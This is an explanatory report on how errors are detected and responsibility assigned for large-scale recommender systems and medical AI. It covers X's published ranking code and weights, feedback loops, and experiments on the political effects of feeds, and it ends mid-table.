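# Oversight and error detection for AI systems deployed at very large scale: recommender systems and medical AI

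## The systems, the people they reach and what counts as an error

A recommender system selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user from a large stock. Medical AI is software built by machine learning (fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules) that informs diagnosis, triage, treatment or health advice, whether or not a regulator treats it as a medical device. Both now produce far more output than any staff could check by hand, so operators, auditors, hospitals and regulators look for errors indirectly. Which method works depends on the type of error.

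### What the systems do

A social media platform holds far more posts than one person could read. When a user opens the app, the recommender system estimates how likely they are to watch, like or reply to each candidate post, and places the posts with the highest estimates at the top. It learns from engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours, such as viewing time or likes, that serve as evidence of interest. Online shops and streaming services work similarly. Users almost never see what the system left out, so they have little chance of noticing a bad selection.

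One form of medical AI is a risk score that runs inside the electronic patient record. It uses entries such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results to calculate a number, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours. A nurse or doctor sees the number, or an alert once it passes a threshold. Another form is software that reads X-rays, scans or photographs of the retina. It marks suspicious areas or moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue.

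Assistants for clinicians use language models, which generate text one fragment at a time from patterns in their training text. Doctors use these assistants to summarise research, condense a patient's chart or draft a visit note. A mistake here is a false or missing sentence in fluent prose, and the clinician has to read closely to catch it. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same technology without a clinician between the model and the user. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began letting adult users in the United States connect their medical records to it (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

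### How many people they reach

Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, counted an average of 3.64 billion daily active people in September 2026, 3% more than a year before. That is an upper limit on the audience for its feeds, because the total also covers the messaging services Messenger and WhatsApp (KSAT, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026) and so includes people who only send messages. Instagram alone had passed 3 billion monthly users by Meta's investor call for the third quarter of 2025, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*. On that call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a plan for one system that would make "trillions of recommendations" a day across Facebook, Instagram and advertising. One trillion a day would be nearly 300 for each of the 3.5 billion people who then used a Meta app daily.

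The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms, defined as those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, drew on risk assessments from 23 such platforms and two search engines for its latest annual report.

The closest thing medicine has to a daily user count is the list of AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised for sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide to that list, counts 1,614 entries in the update of September 4, 2026, and puts radiology's share at 76%. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates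 thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study which found that many specialties that account for much of American clinical work barely appear on the list.

The number of devices on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is a poor measure of how many people they reach, because it counts authorisations and a listed device may run in a thousand hospitals or in none. The list also lags behind the FDA's decisions. According to its notes, a device has to wait for a later update if its decision summary comes out too late. More importantly, The Medical Futurist reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a language model, so the list omits the assistants and chatbots with which doctors and patients now have most contact.

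For those tools the evidence comes from surveys. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its chart shows that 72% of respondents used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's announcement, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reaches its higher figure by adding the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. Part of the rise since 2024 may come from the questionnaire, which listed 17 possible uses in 2026 and 15 before. Physicians interested in AI may also have been more willing to take part. Most of the use is for clerical work or for consulting the medical literature. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12%.

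Patients have also taken up AI quickly. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. In a larger KFF poll in May, 29% said they used AI for this at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's own count of July 2026. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) had put the figure at one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million. OpenAI described health questions differently in the two counts, so the growth between them is only approximate.

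Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may be just as pleased with a confident wrong answer. A later visit to a doctor could expose the mistake, but in KFF's winter poll only 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health went on to consult one. Doctors also often do not know that a patient has used a chatbot. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, and 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

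### Malfunctions, wrong targets and contested effects

A malfunction is a departure from what the system's makers specified. For example, a social network might promise to hide posts from accounts a user has blocked, but an update to its Android app could skip the filtering step, so the posts reappear. Similarly, a hospital's kidney-risk score might take creatinine, a waste product in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. If the laboratory switches to micromoles per litre, a healthy reading of 1 arrives as 88, and the score marks healthy patients as being in kidney failure.

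Both cases have a written specification, so an engineer can search the system's logs for breaches of it. The network's logs would contain deliveries to users who had blocked the author. The hospital's would contain creatinine readings far outside the range doctors see in patients, which the engineer could find without waiting for a patient to fall ill. The method works only if someone decided beforehand to record the right details.

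A system has a wrong target when it does what its makers specified, but the quantity it predicts or maximises is a poor stand-in for what people need. Suppose a video site ranks home-repair videos by viewing time. One video explains how to fix a leaking tap so badly that viewers replay it repeatedly, and the replays push it to the top. Or suppose a hospital wants to phone the discharged patients who are most likely to get worse at home, but its software predicts who will be readmitted to that hospital. A patient who goes to a different hospital or dies at home is recorded as a success.

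The logs in these examples would show no errors. The readmission score could even pass a statistical check, because its predictions might match recorded readmissions very closely. People can find the fault only by comparing the output with the outcome that matters, which the system never measured. The video site would have to ask viewers whether the tap still leaks. The hospital would have to link its records to the death register and to other hospitals' admissions. Such data arrive late and cost money, which is one reason a wrong target can go uncorrected for years.

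A contested effect is one that some people count as harm and others do not. If a feed begins to favour posts with many replies, its users might see more arguments about local politics. Some may be glad to know what the council is doing, while others may find their neighbours harder to like. In a breast-screening programme, new image-reading software might find 5 more cancers in every 10,000 women and call back 200 more healthy women for further tests. One doctor might consider this an improvement because five women are diagnosed earlier, while another might consider it harmful because the extra tests frighten 200 healthy women and some women may be treated for tumours that would never have caused trouble.

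Settling a dispute like this takes an experiment and an agreed standard. The experiment tests whether the system caused the effect. Comparing heavy and light users proves little, because people who like political argument would see more of it under almost any ranking. Platforms therefore use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a system and compare the results. A screening programme can randomise women or clinics. But even a perfect trial of the screening software would produce only the numbers 5 and 200. Someone with the authority to set the standard must still decide how many recalls an earlier diagnosis is worth, preferably before anyone knows which answer will suit them.

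Real cases can be hard to classify. BestMediaInfo reported that on a 2025 call, Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that recommendations were lifting engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads. For Meta, this means the system is working as intended. The European Board for Digital Services lists the pursuit of engagement and time spent as a risk factor for compulsive or addiction-like use. Viewing time is a wrong target if users regret the extra minutes, but the effect is contested if they disagree about whether the minutes were well spent. The Board does not settle which of these applies. It writes that such designs "may lead" to these risks and compiles reports from platforms and outside groups, without estimating how many people are harmed.

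The classification also affects which errors reach a regulator. American manufacturers report medical device problems through an FDA system whose categories are malfunction, injury and death, according to a complaint by the American Hospital Association in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The imaginary readmission score fits none of these categories until someone traces an injury or death to it.

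### Duties before harm and liability after it

A duty to prevent harm applies before anything has gone wrong. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole, every year. A company can breach such a duty by failing to check for risks, even if nobody is hurt. Liability is the obligation to compensate or answer for harm that has already occurred. The injured side normally has to show the harm, a causal link to the defendant's conduct or product, and often fault. A hospital might comply with every rule and still lose a lawsuit, or neglect its checks for years and never face one.

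Claims about past harm can lead to obligations about future conduct. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to resolve litigation over teenagers' mental health and social media, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion. KSAT reports that as part of the settlement Meta also agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook.

Physicians want both clear liability and a duty to monitor products after they go on sale. The American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average, and 31% of respondents put them first. Post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence about a product's safety and performance once it is on sale, came second. This duty probably matters more than liability when a system has the wrong target.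 Liability depends on an injured person suspecting the software, and the family of a man who died at home has no reason to suspect that software left him off a list of patients to telephone.

### The problem of many hands

Even a family that did suspect the list would struggle to say who was at fault. Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands: when many people and organisations each contributed to a harm, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. A single recommendation or clinical prediction passes through at least these:

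| Contribution | Recommendation | Clinical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Executives and product managers who pick the measure that the feed maximises | The vendor or hospital managers who pick the outcome to predict |
| Supplying the data | Users, through their engagement signals; people and advertisers who post | Clinicians, billing coders and laboratories, through their entries in the record |
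| Building and testing | Machine-learning engineers; contractors who label content | The vendor's engineers; researchers who validate the model |
| Setting limits | Policy staff who decide what to demote or remove | The regulator, where the software is a device; the hospital committee that sets the alert threshold |
| Putting it into service | Engineers who release the app and its updates | Hospital IT staff who connect the model to the record |
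| Acting on the output | The user who watches, buys or shares | The nurse or doctor who follows the alert or overrides it |

In the readmission example, the vendor's engineers predicted readmissions because the managers had asked for them, and the managers had chosen that outcome because their database recorded it. A committee confirmed that the predictions were accurate, and a nurse telephoned the patients at the top of the list. We usually blame people for harm that they helped to cause and could have foreseen, but here the knowledge needed to foresee the death was divided among several people. The managers knew what the database left out, the engineers knew how heavily the model relied on the database, and the nurse knew neither. Responsibility for a recommendation is spread even more widely, because the past behaviour of millions of other users helps to determine what any one user sees.

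Someone may still have been able to prevent the harm. The people and organisations in the table differ greatly in power: whoever chooses the goal can change it for everyone, while a nurse can at most override one prediction at a time. Physicians seem to be aware of the difference. When the American Medical Association asked them about decisions to adopt AI, 55% wanted to be consulted and 30% wanted responsibility for implementation. Lawmakers can also avoid having to work out who was at fault by placing a duty on one organisation in advance, whoever inside it made the mistake, as the Digital Services Act does with the company that provides the platform. A clinical prediction usually has no single organisation in charge of it, because the manufacturer, the hospital and the clinician each control a different part.

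## How a recommender system chooses what people see

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The code assembles the For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app. Other large platforms use broadly similar steps, so X's feed is a useful example even though the company keeps important parts private.

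### One page load, step by step

Each time a user loads the feed, X's servers build a new one. They first fetch the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows, as X (2026) explained in the documentation for its May release.

The next step, retrieval, cuts millions of posts down to a shortlist, because detailed predictions about every post would take far too long. The servers collect recent posts from the accounts the user follows and search for suitable posts by strangers. For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and another network gives every post a position on the same map. The posts that best match the user's position join the shortlist. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the shortlist held about 1,700 posts in the code that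 X released in 2025.

A single position on the map suits some users badly. Someone who likes both chess and gardening might land halfway between the two, near posts about neither. TikTok's engineers describe this problem in *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026). Their model generates several positions for each user, so that one can fall near chess videos and another near gardening videos. In A/B tests, two launches of this method raised engagement with the category of content it served by 4.1%, and general engagement by 0.01%. TikTok therefore uses engagement to judge even its shortlist, which is made before any ranking.

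X's servers look up each post's text, author and media, and discard posts the user should not get, including duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and anything more than 48 hours old.

A model called Phoenix then makes the predictions. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and its design comes from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI released. For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking the post, watching its video or muting its author. X's documentation lists 15 such reactions, though the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 in the May code. Phoenix assesses each post separately, so the other posts on the shortlist do not affect the predictions for that post.

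X's software combines the predictions into a score and then adjusts it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the adjustments in the version that X released in August. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. If one author has several posts on the list, the later ones lose a growing share of their scores, up to three quarters. Another program rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike, which slightly lowers predicted engagement. A boost for little-known authors can also lift a recent post with few views to about fifteenth place.

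A last check removes deleted posts and posts that X has labelled as spam or too violent. Some labels hide a post only from people who don't follow its author, so the author may keep getting likes from followers while the post stops reaching new readers. The app then displays the feed, mixed with advertisements, and logs what the user does with it. The servers fetch these records at the next page load, and X's engineers use records like these to train Phoenix.

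### How the weights set the order

The score comes from a short formula:

score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose a feed has two candidate posts and predicts only likes and replies. A reply counts as much as ten likes under the first pair of weights below, and as much as two under the second.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
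|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 |

Post A ranks higher with the first pair of weights and post B with the second, although the predictions are the same. The order flips when the weight for a reply is about 3.3 times the weight for a like. Better predictions would not help the engineers choose the weights, because the weights express what the company wants from its users. A platform that wants conversation will give replies a high weight, which also promotes posts that people reply to because they are angry.

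X's weights from August 2026, as Antipov lists them, include these:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quotation or private message | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A reply has ten times the weight of a like. In 2023 it had 27 times the weight, according to documentation that Bekavac and Mayer cite. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 code, notes that platforms often adjust such weights.

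Some readers of the code concluded from the weight for a report that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's engineers added a correction explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. On average, a viewer is less than a thousandth as likely to report a post as to like it. If a post has a 10% chance of being liked, that adds 0.05 to its score. Its chance of being reported would typically be below 0.01%, which subtracts at most 0.023. The negative weight is so large because reports are so rare that they would otherwise hardly affect the score.

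The engineers also explained why a crowd cannot easily reduce a post's reach by reporting it. A report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and it counts only if that person saw the post in their home feed. People who follow a link from a group chat to report a post should therefore have little effect.

### What the published code leaves out

X's releases have become much more informative. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code had a default value of zero, and the real values were missing. They also found 13 places where the running code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The August 2026 release included ranking weights and the code for training Phoenix, but outsiders still cannot use it to reproduce a real user's feed.

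One thing missing from X's release is the data. The formula needs the user's history, and Phoenix learned from the histories of millions of others. X could not publish these histories without exposing private behaviour. A former Twitter executive, criticising the first release in an interview with Fortune (2023), called publishing the algorithm without its training data "completely dishonest". That seems too harsh, since the weights alone reveal a good deal about the company's priorities, though not who will see which post.

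The August release also omits the numbers inside Phoenix, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release. Engineers call these weights too, but training sets them automatically, whereas people choose the ranking weights in the table. X's May release included a small trained version of Phoenix with two layers, which lets outsiders run the code but not obtain the live system's predictions. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X said outside researchers had trained and run Phoenix themselves before the August release. That is good evidence that the code works, but a model trained on different data would still make different predictions from the live system.

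This omission matters more as the model replaces explicit rules. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code contained a rule, which anyone could read, that raised a post's score if its author had a blue checkmark, which users can buy. It multiplied the score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 code the multipliers no longer applied, but the checkmark was one of the ranking model's inputs, so paying for it might raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect.

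Outsiders still can't see X's live settings. Some values depend on which experiment a user is in, and X can change them at any time without updating the public copy. X also withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers could learn to evade them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Secrecy is reasonable for spam, but it also keeps outsiders from examining decisions that wrongly hide legitimate posts.

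Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### The feedback loop

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier choices helped produce. A post near the top of the feed gets more attention, and the system logs that attention as evidence that people like the post. Engineers train the next version of the model on that log. A post that the system never displayed doesn't appear in the log, even if people would have enjoyed it.

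Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured how a post's position affects whether people choose it, in a randomised experiment with 585 American users of the discussion site Reddit. Participants saw screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, each showing ten posts, and picked one to three that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so differences between positions could not come from the posts themselves. A post had about 40% lower odds of being picked in sixth to tenth place than at the top. Participants seldom named position as a reason for their choices, and position did not measurably affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they considered a post.

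Suppose two posts are equally interesting and 20% of viewers pick the one at the top. A 40% cut in the odds means that about 13% pick the one lower down. An engineer who treated the logged choices as a measure of interest would conclude that the first post was about 50% more interesting, and a model trained on the log would put that post on top for the next group of viewers. The effect could be larger or smaller on a real feed, because the participants were looking at still images and had to choose something. Lower posts would very likely still be picked less often, since people who stop scrolling never reach them.

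Engineers can weaken the loop by including a post's position in the training data, so that the model learns to separate the effect of position from users' interest, or by showing some posts at random to find out how people react. X's boost for little-known authors has a similar benefit, because it can produce data on how people react to their posts.

The loop also helps explain why clicking "not interested" can seem to do nothing. The click gives Phoenix one more example to learn from rather than banning the topic, while every pause over a similar post adds an example that suggests interest. Users produce viewing time whenever they look at the feed, but they have to make an effort to click "not interested".

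Suppose a user often watches videos of street fights. The model predicts a 60% chance that the user will watch the next one for a long time and a 0.5% chance that they will click "not interested". If a long viewing had a weight of 1 (an invented figure) and a "not interested" click had X's weight of −43.2, the video would score 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38. If the user then clicked "not interested" on a fight video and the model doubled its estimate for the next one to 1%, the score would fall to 0.60 − 0.43 = 0.17. A gardening video with a 10% chance of a long viewing and almost no chance of a "not interested" click would score 0.10, so the fight video would still rank higher.

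Repeated negative-feedback clicks could still help, because the fight video's score would fall to zero once the predicted chance of such a click reached about 1.4%. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula was welcome because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time on these clicks, but clearer and more direct controls would be far better.

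### Engagement signals and stated preferences

Engagement signals are useful partly because they are plentiful. Every user produces them at every visit with almost no effort, whereas few people would answer a survey about each post. The signals also keep up with changing tastes. When a user takes up baking, a few bread videos watched to the end are enough to show the new interest. For most subjects, watching probably indicates interest, and deliberate acts such as following an author are stronger evidence.

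Some evidence suggests that users like the results enough to come back. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that feeds ranked by engagement retain more users than chronological ones. But retention is an ambiguous measure of satisfaction, because people also return to services they wish they used less.

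People's behaviour differs most clearly from their stated wishes when a post makes them angry, and a furious reply still counts as a reply, just as a grateful one does. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that tested whether this affects what people see. The participants completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which range from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored posts for the same values in each participant's For You feed and in their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that agreed with them. Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

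This is good evidence that engagement ranking does not simply give people more of what they care about, but weaker evidence that they would prefer a different feed. Schwartz's values are general principles for living, and a person who values humility may still want to read about boxers. Some users may also welcome the extra disagreement, so the finding could be evidence of an effect that users disagree about, as well as evidence that the system optimizes for the wrong target.

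Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Stanford study, built an alternative that ranks posts by the user's stated values. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses out of the 19, such as caring or achievement. The user gives each value a positive weight to see more of it or a negative weight to see less, and the software combines the weights with the labels to score the post. The arithmetic resembles X's formula, but the user sets the weights, and the labels describe the post instead of the user's likely reaction to it.

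The team tested this in two experiments with participants' own X feeds. In the first, with 141 people, the weights came from a values questionnaire. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Each participant then saw a value-ranked feed and X's original side by side, without labels, and had to say which was which. Participants could tell them apart, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the difficulty levelled off.

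The researchers also compared the order of posts in 188 re-ranked feeds with X's order, using Kendall's τ, a measure that is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06, which means that a pair of posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sorting posts by length might produce a similar average, so this result is not evidence that the value-ranked feeds were better. The recognition test is more informative because it shows that people could see the effect of their choices, though it does not measure whether they would still want the feed a month later.

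Ranking by values also has risks. The Stanford researchers, who have made a browser extension that re-ranks feeds this way, warn that it could show people little beyond what already matches their tastes. As one alternative, they suggest promoting posts that appeal to values shared by people who otherwise disagree. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a platform or government that controlled the weights could use them to impose its own values on everyone.

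## What experiments show about the effects of algorithmic feeds

The randomised experiments described here come from academics, though platforms also constantly run A/B tests on their feeds for their own purposes. Some of the academic experiments suggest that a feed can shift some political opinions by a few percentage points, but several large ones found no political effect. Any effect on adults' general wellbeing has been too small to detect.

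### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X's users could choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each one to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

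About three quarters of the participants (3,759) had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the other 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. The design therefore contained two experiments, one in each group, comparing people who switched to the other feed with those who stayed.

Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets.

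| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) |
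| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |

The intervals are wide, so the true shift in policy priorities could be anywhere from under one point to nearly nine. With so many survey questions, a few answers might also have shifted by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations (P = 0.004), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the increase, although the sample was too small to compare parties reliably.

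The algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). Party loyalty probably changes too slowly for seven weeks to matter, while many people's opinions about a current investigation or a foreign war are less firm.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%), conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and liberal posts (33%, compared with 32%). It moved people to the right even though it contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

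Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. An effect equal and opposite to that of switching it on would have lowered the index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, but the index rose by a statistically insignificant 0.02. Three times as many people had the algorithm switched off as had it switched on, so the researchers would very likely have detected a reversal.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see posts from those accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025)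 supports part of this explanation. It reports that during the 2022 US midterm elections, the accounts people followed strongly influenced what they saw on Twitter, and that recommended posts leaned slightly to the right.

But Gauthier and colleagues inferred the lasting effect from two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same person. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but the groups might also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they read.

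### Meta's 2020 experiments and the emergency measures

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *Science* published the results in 2023. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments on the two platforms limited reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising. Stray, Baker and colleagues note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) that these changes had no effect on political attitudes either.

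In the letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, September 2024), Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and colleagues criticized the feed study for ignoring temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm. Jackson describes their criticism in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (2024). According to University College Dublin, where Grabowicz now works, Meta introduced 63 such changes around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. The critics estimate that the new algorithm cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. In March 2021 Facebook's feed went back to showing a higher share of untrustworthy news.

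The changes matter because the study's control group used the algorithmic feed. For part of the experiment, the researchers were therefore comparing chronological order with an unusually cautious version of Facebook. Readers who assume this version was typical would overestimate how well Facebook's algorithm normally limits misinformation.

This objection is serious for the study's findings about misinformation but weaker for its findings about attitudes. The emergency measures could have hidden a political effect only if the misinformation they removed changes people's minds. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment from the same election that cut exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% for several months. The cut had no measurable effect on attitudes, perhaps because the average user already saw little from such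 sources. The evidence is not conclusive, because Meta's measures may also have reduced exposure in that experiment's control group. Still, if a 70% cut had no detectable effect, a 24% cut probably did not hide a large one.

### Whether the X result reconciles the two

The X experiment suggests a simpler explanation for Meta's null result, which is that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of the effect it had when people first encountered it. Switching off the algorithm on X also changed no political attitudes, in a summer without a national election. Meta's null result can therefore be explained without the emergency measures.

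Only half of this explanation is supported by evidence from both companies' platforms. The Meta experiment had no group that moved from a chronological feed to the algorithm, so nobody knows whether that would have shifted opinions on Facebook in 2020. The process might also be weaker on Facebook, where users have traditionally seen many posts from friends and relatives they know offline, whereas an X user can easily start following a stranger whose post appeared in the feed. The platforms also have different owners and attract different kinds of political discussion.

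Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely are useful because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* describes a larger trial with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in which a randomly chosen subset deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not reach the significance threshold set in advance. These findings are consistent with followed accounts causing the political effect, but also with many other explanations, since people who deactivate Facebook also lose their groups, their friends' news and the advertisements.

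The X result therefore makes Meta's null result compatible with a real political effect of Facebook's algorithm, without providing evidence that there was one.

### Re-ranking hostile political posts

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in dozens of ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one factor. *Science* published their study in 2025, but the figures below come from the preprint.

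The team built a browser extension that intercepted a participant's For You feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the changes began.

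In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed one of two parallel experiments. In each, participants used their feeds normally for three days, and then the extension changed the treatment group's feeds for a week. In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. It did not remove any posts (Stanford University, 2025). In the second, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds.

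Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare each change to about three years of long-term growth in American polarisation. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but two separate groups moved in opposite directions as predicted. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

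This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, but weaker evidence against X's own algorithm, because the study did not compare it with a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues did make that comparison and found no effect on polarisation. Both results could be true if chronological feeds also contain plenty of hostile posts.

It is uncertain whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their engagement with the platform. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog, describing the published study, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

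### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankers, three of which they selected through a competition among researchers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study included 9,386 US adults, of whom 2,729 were in a control group whose rankings did not change.

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
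- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
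- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news organisations across the political spectrum, up to 15% of what a user saw.

The table gives the effects that were statistically significant at the 5% level, and a dash marks the rest. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. The user experience index covers whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something harmful on the platforms.

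| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
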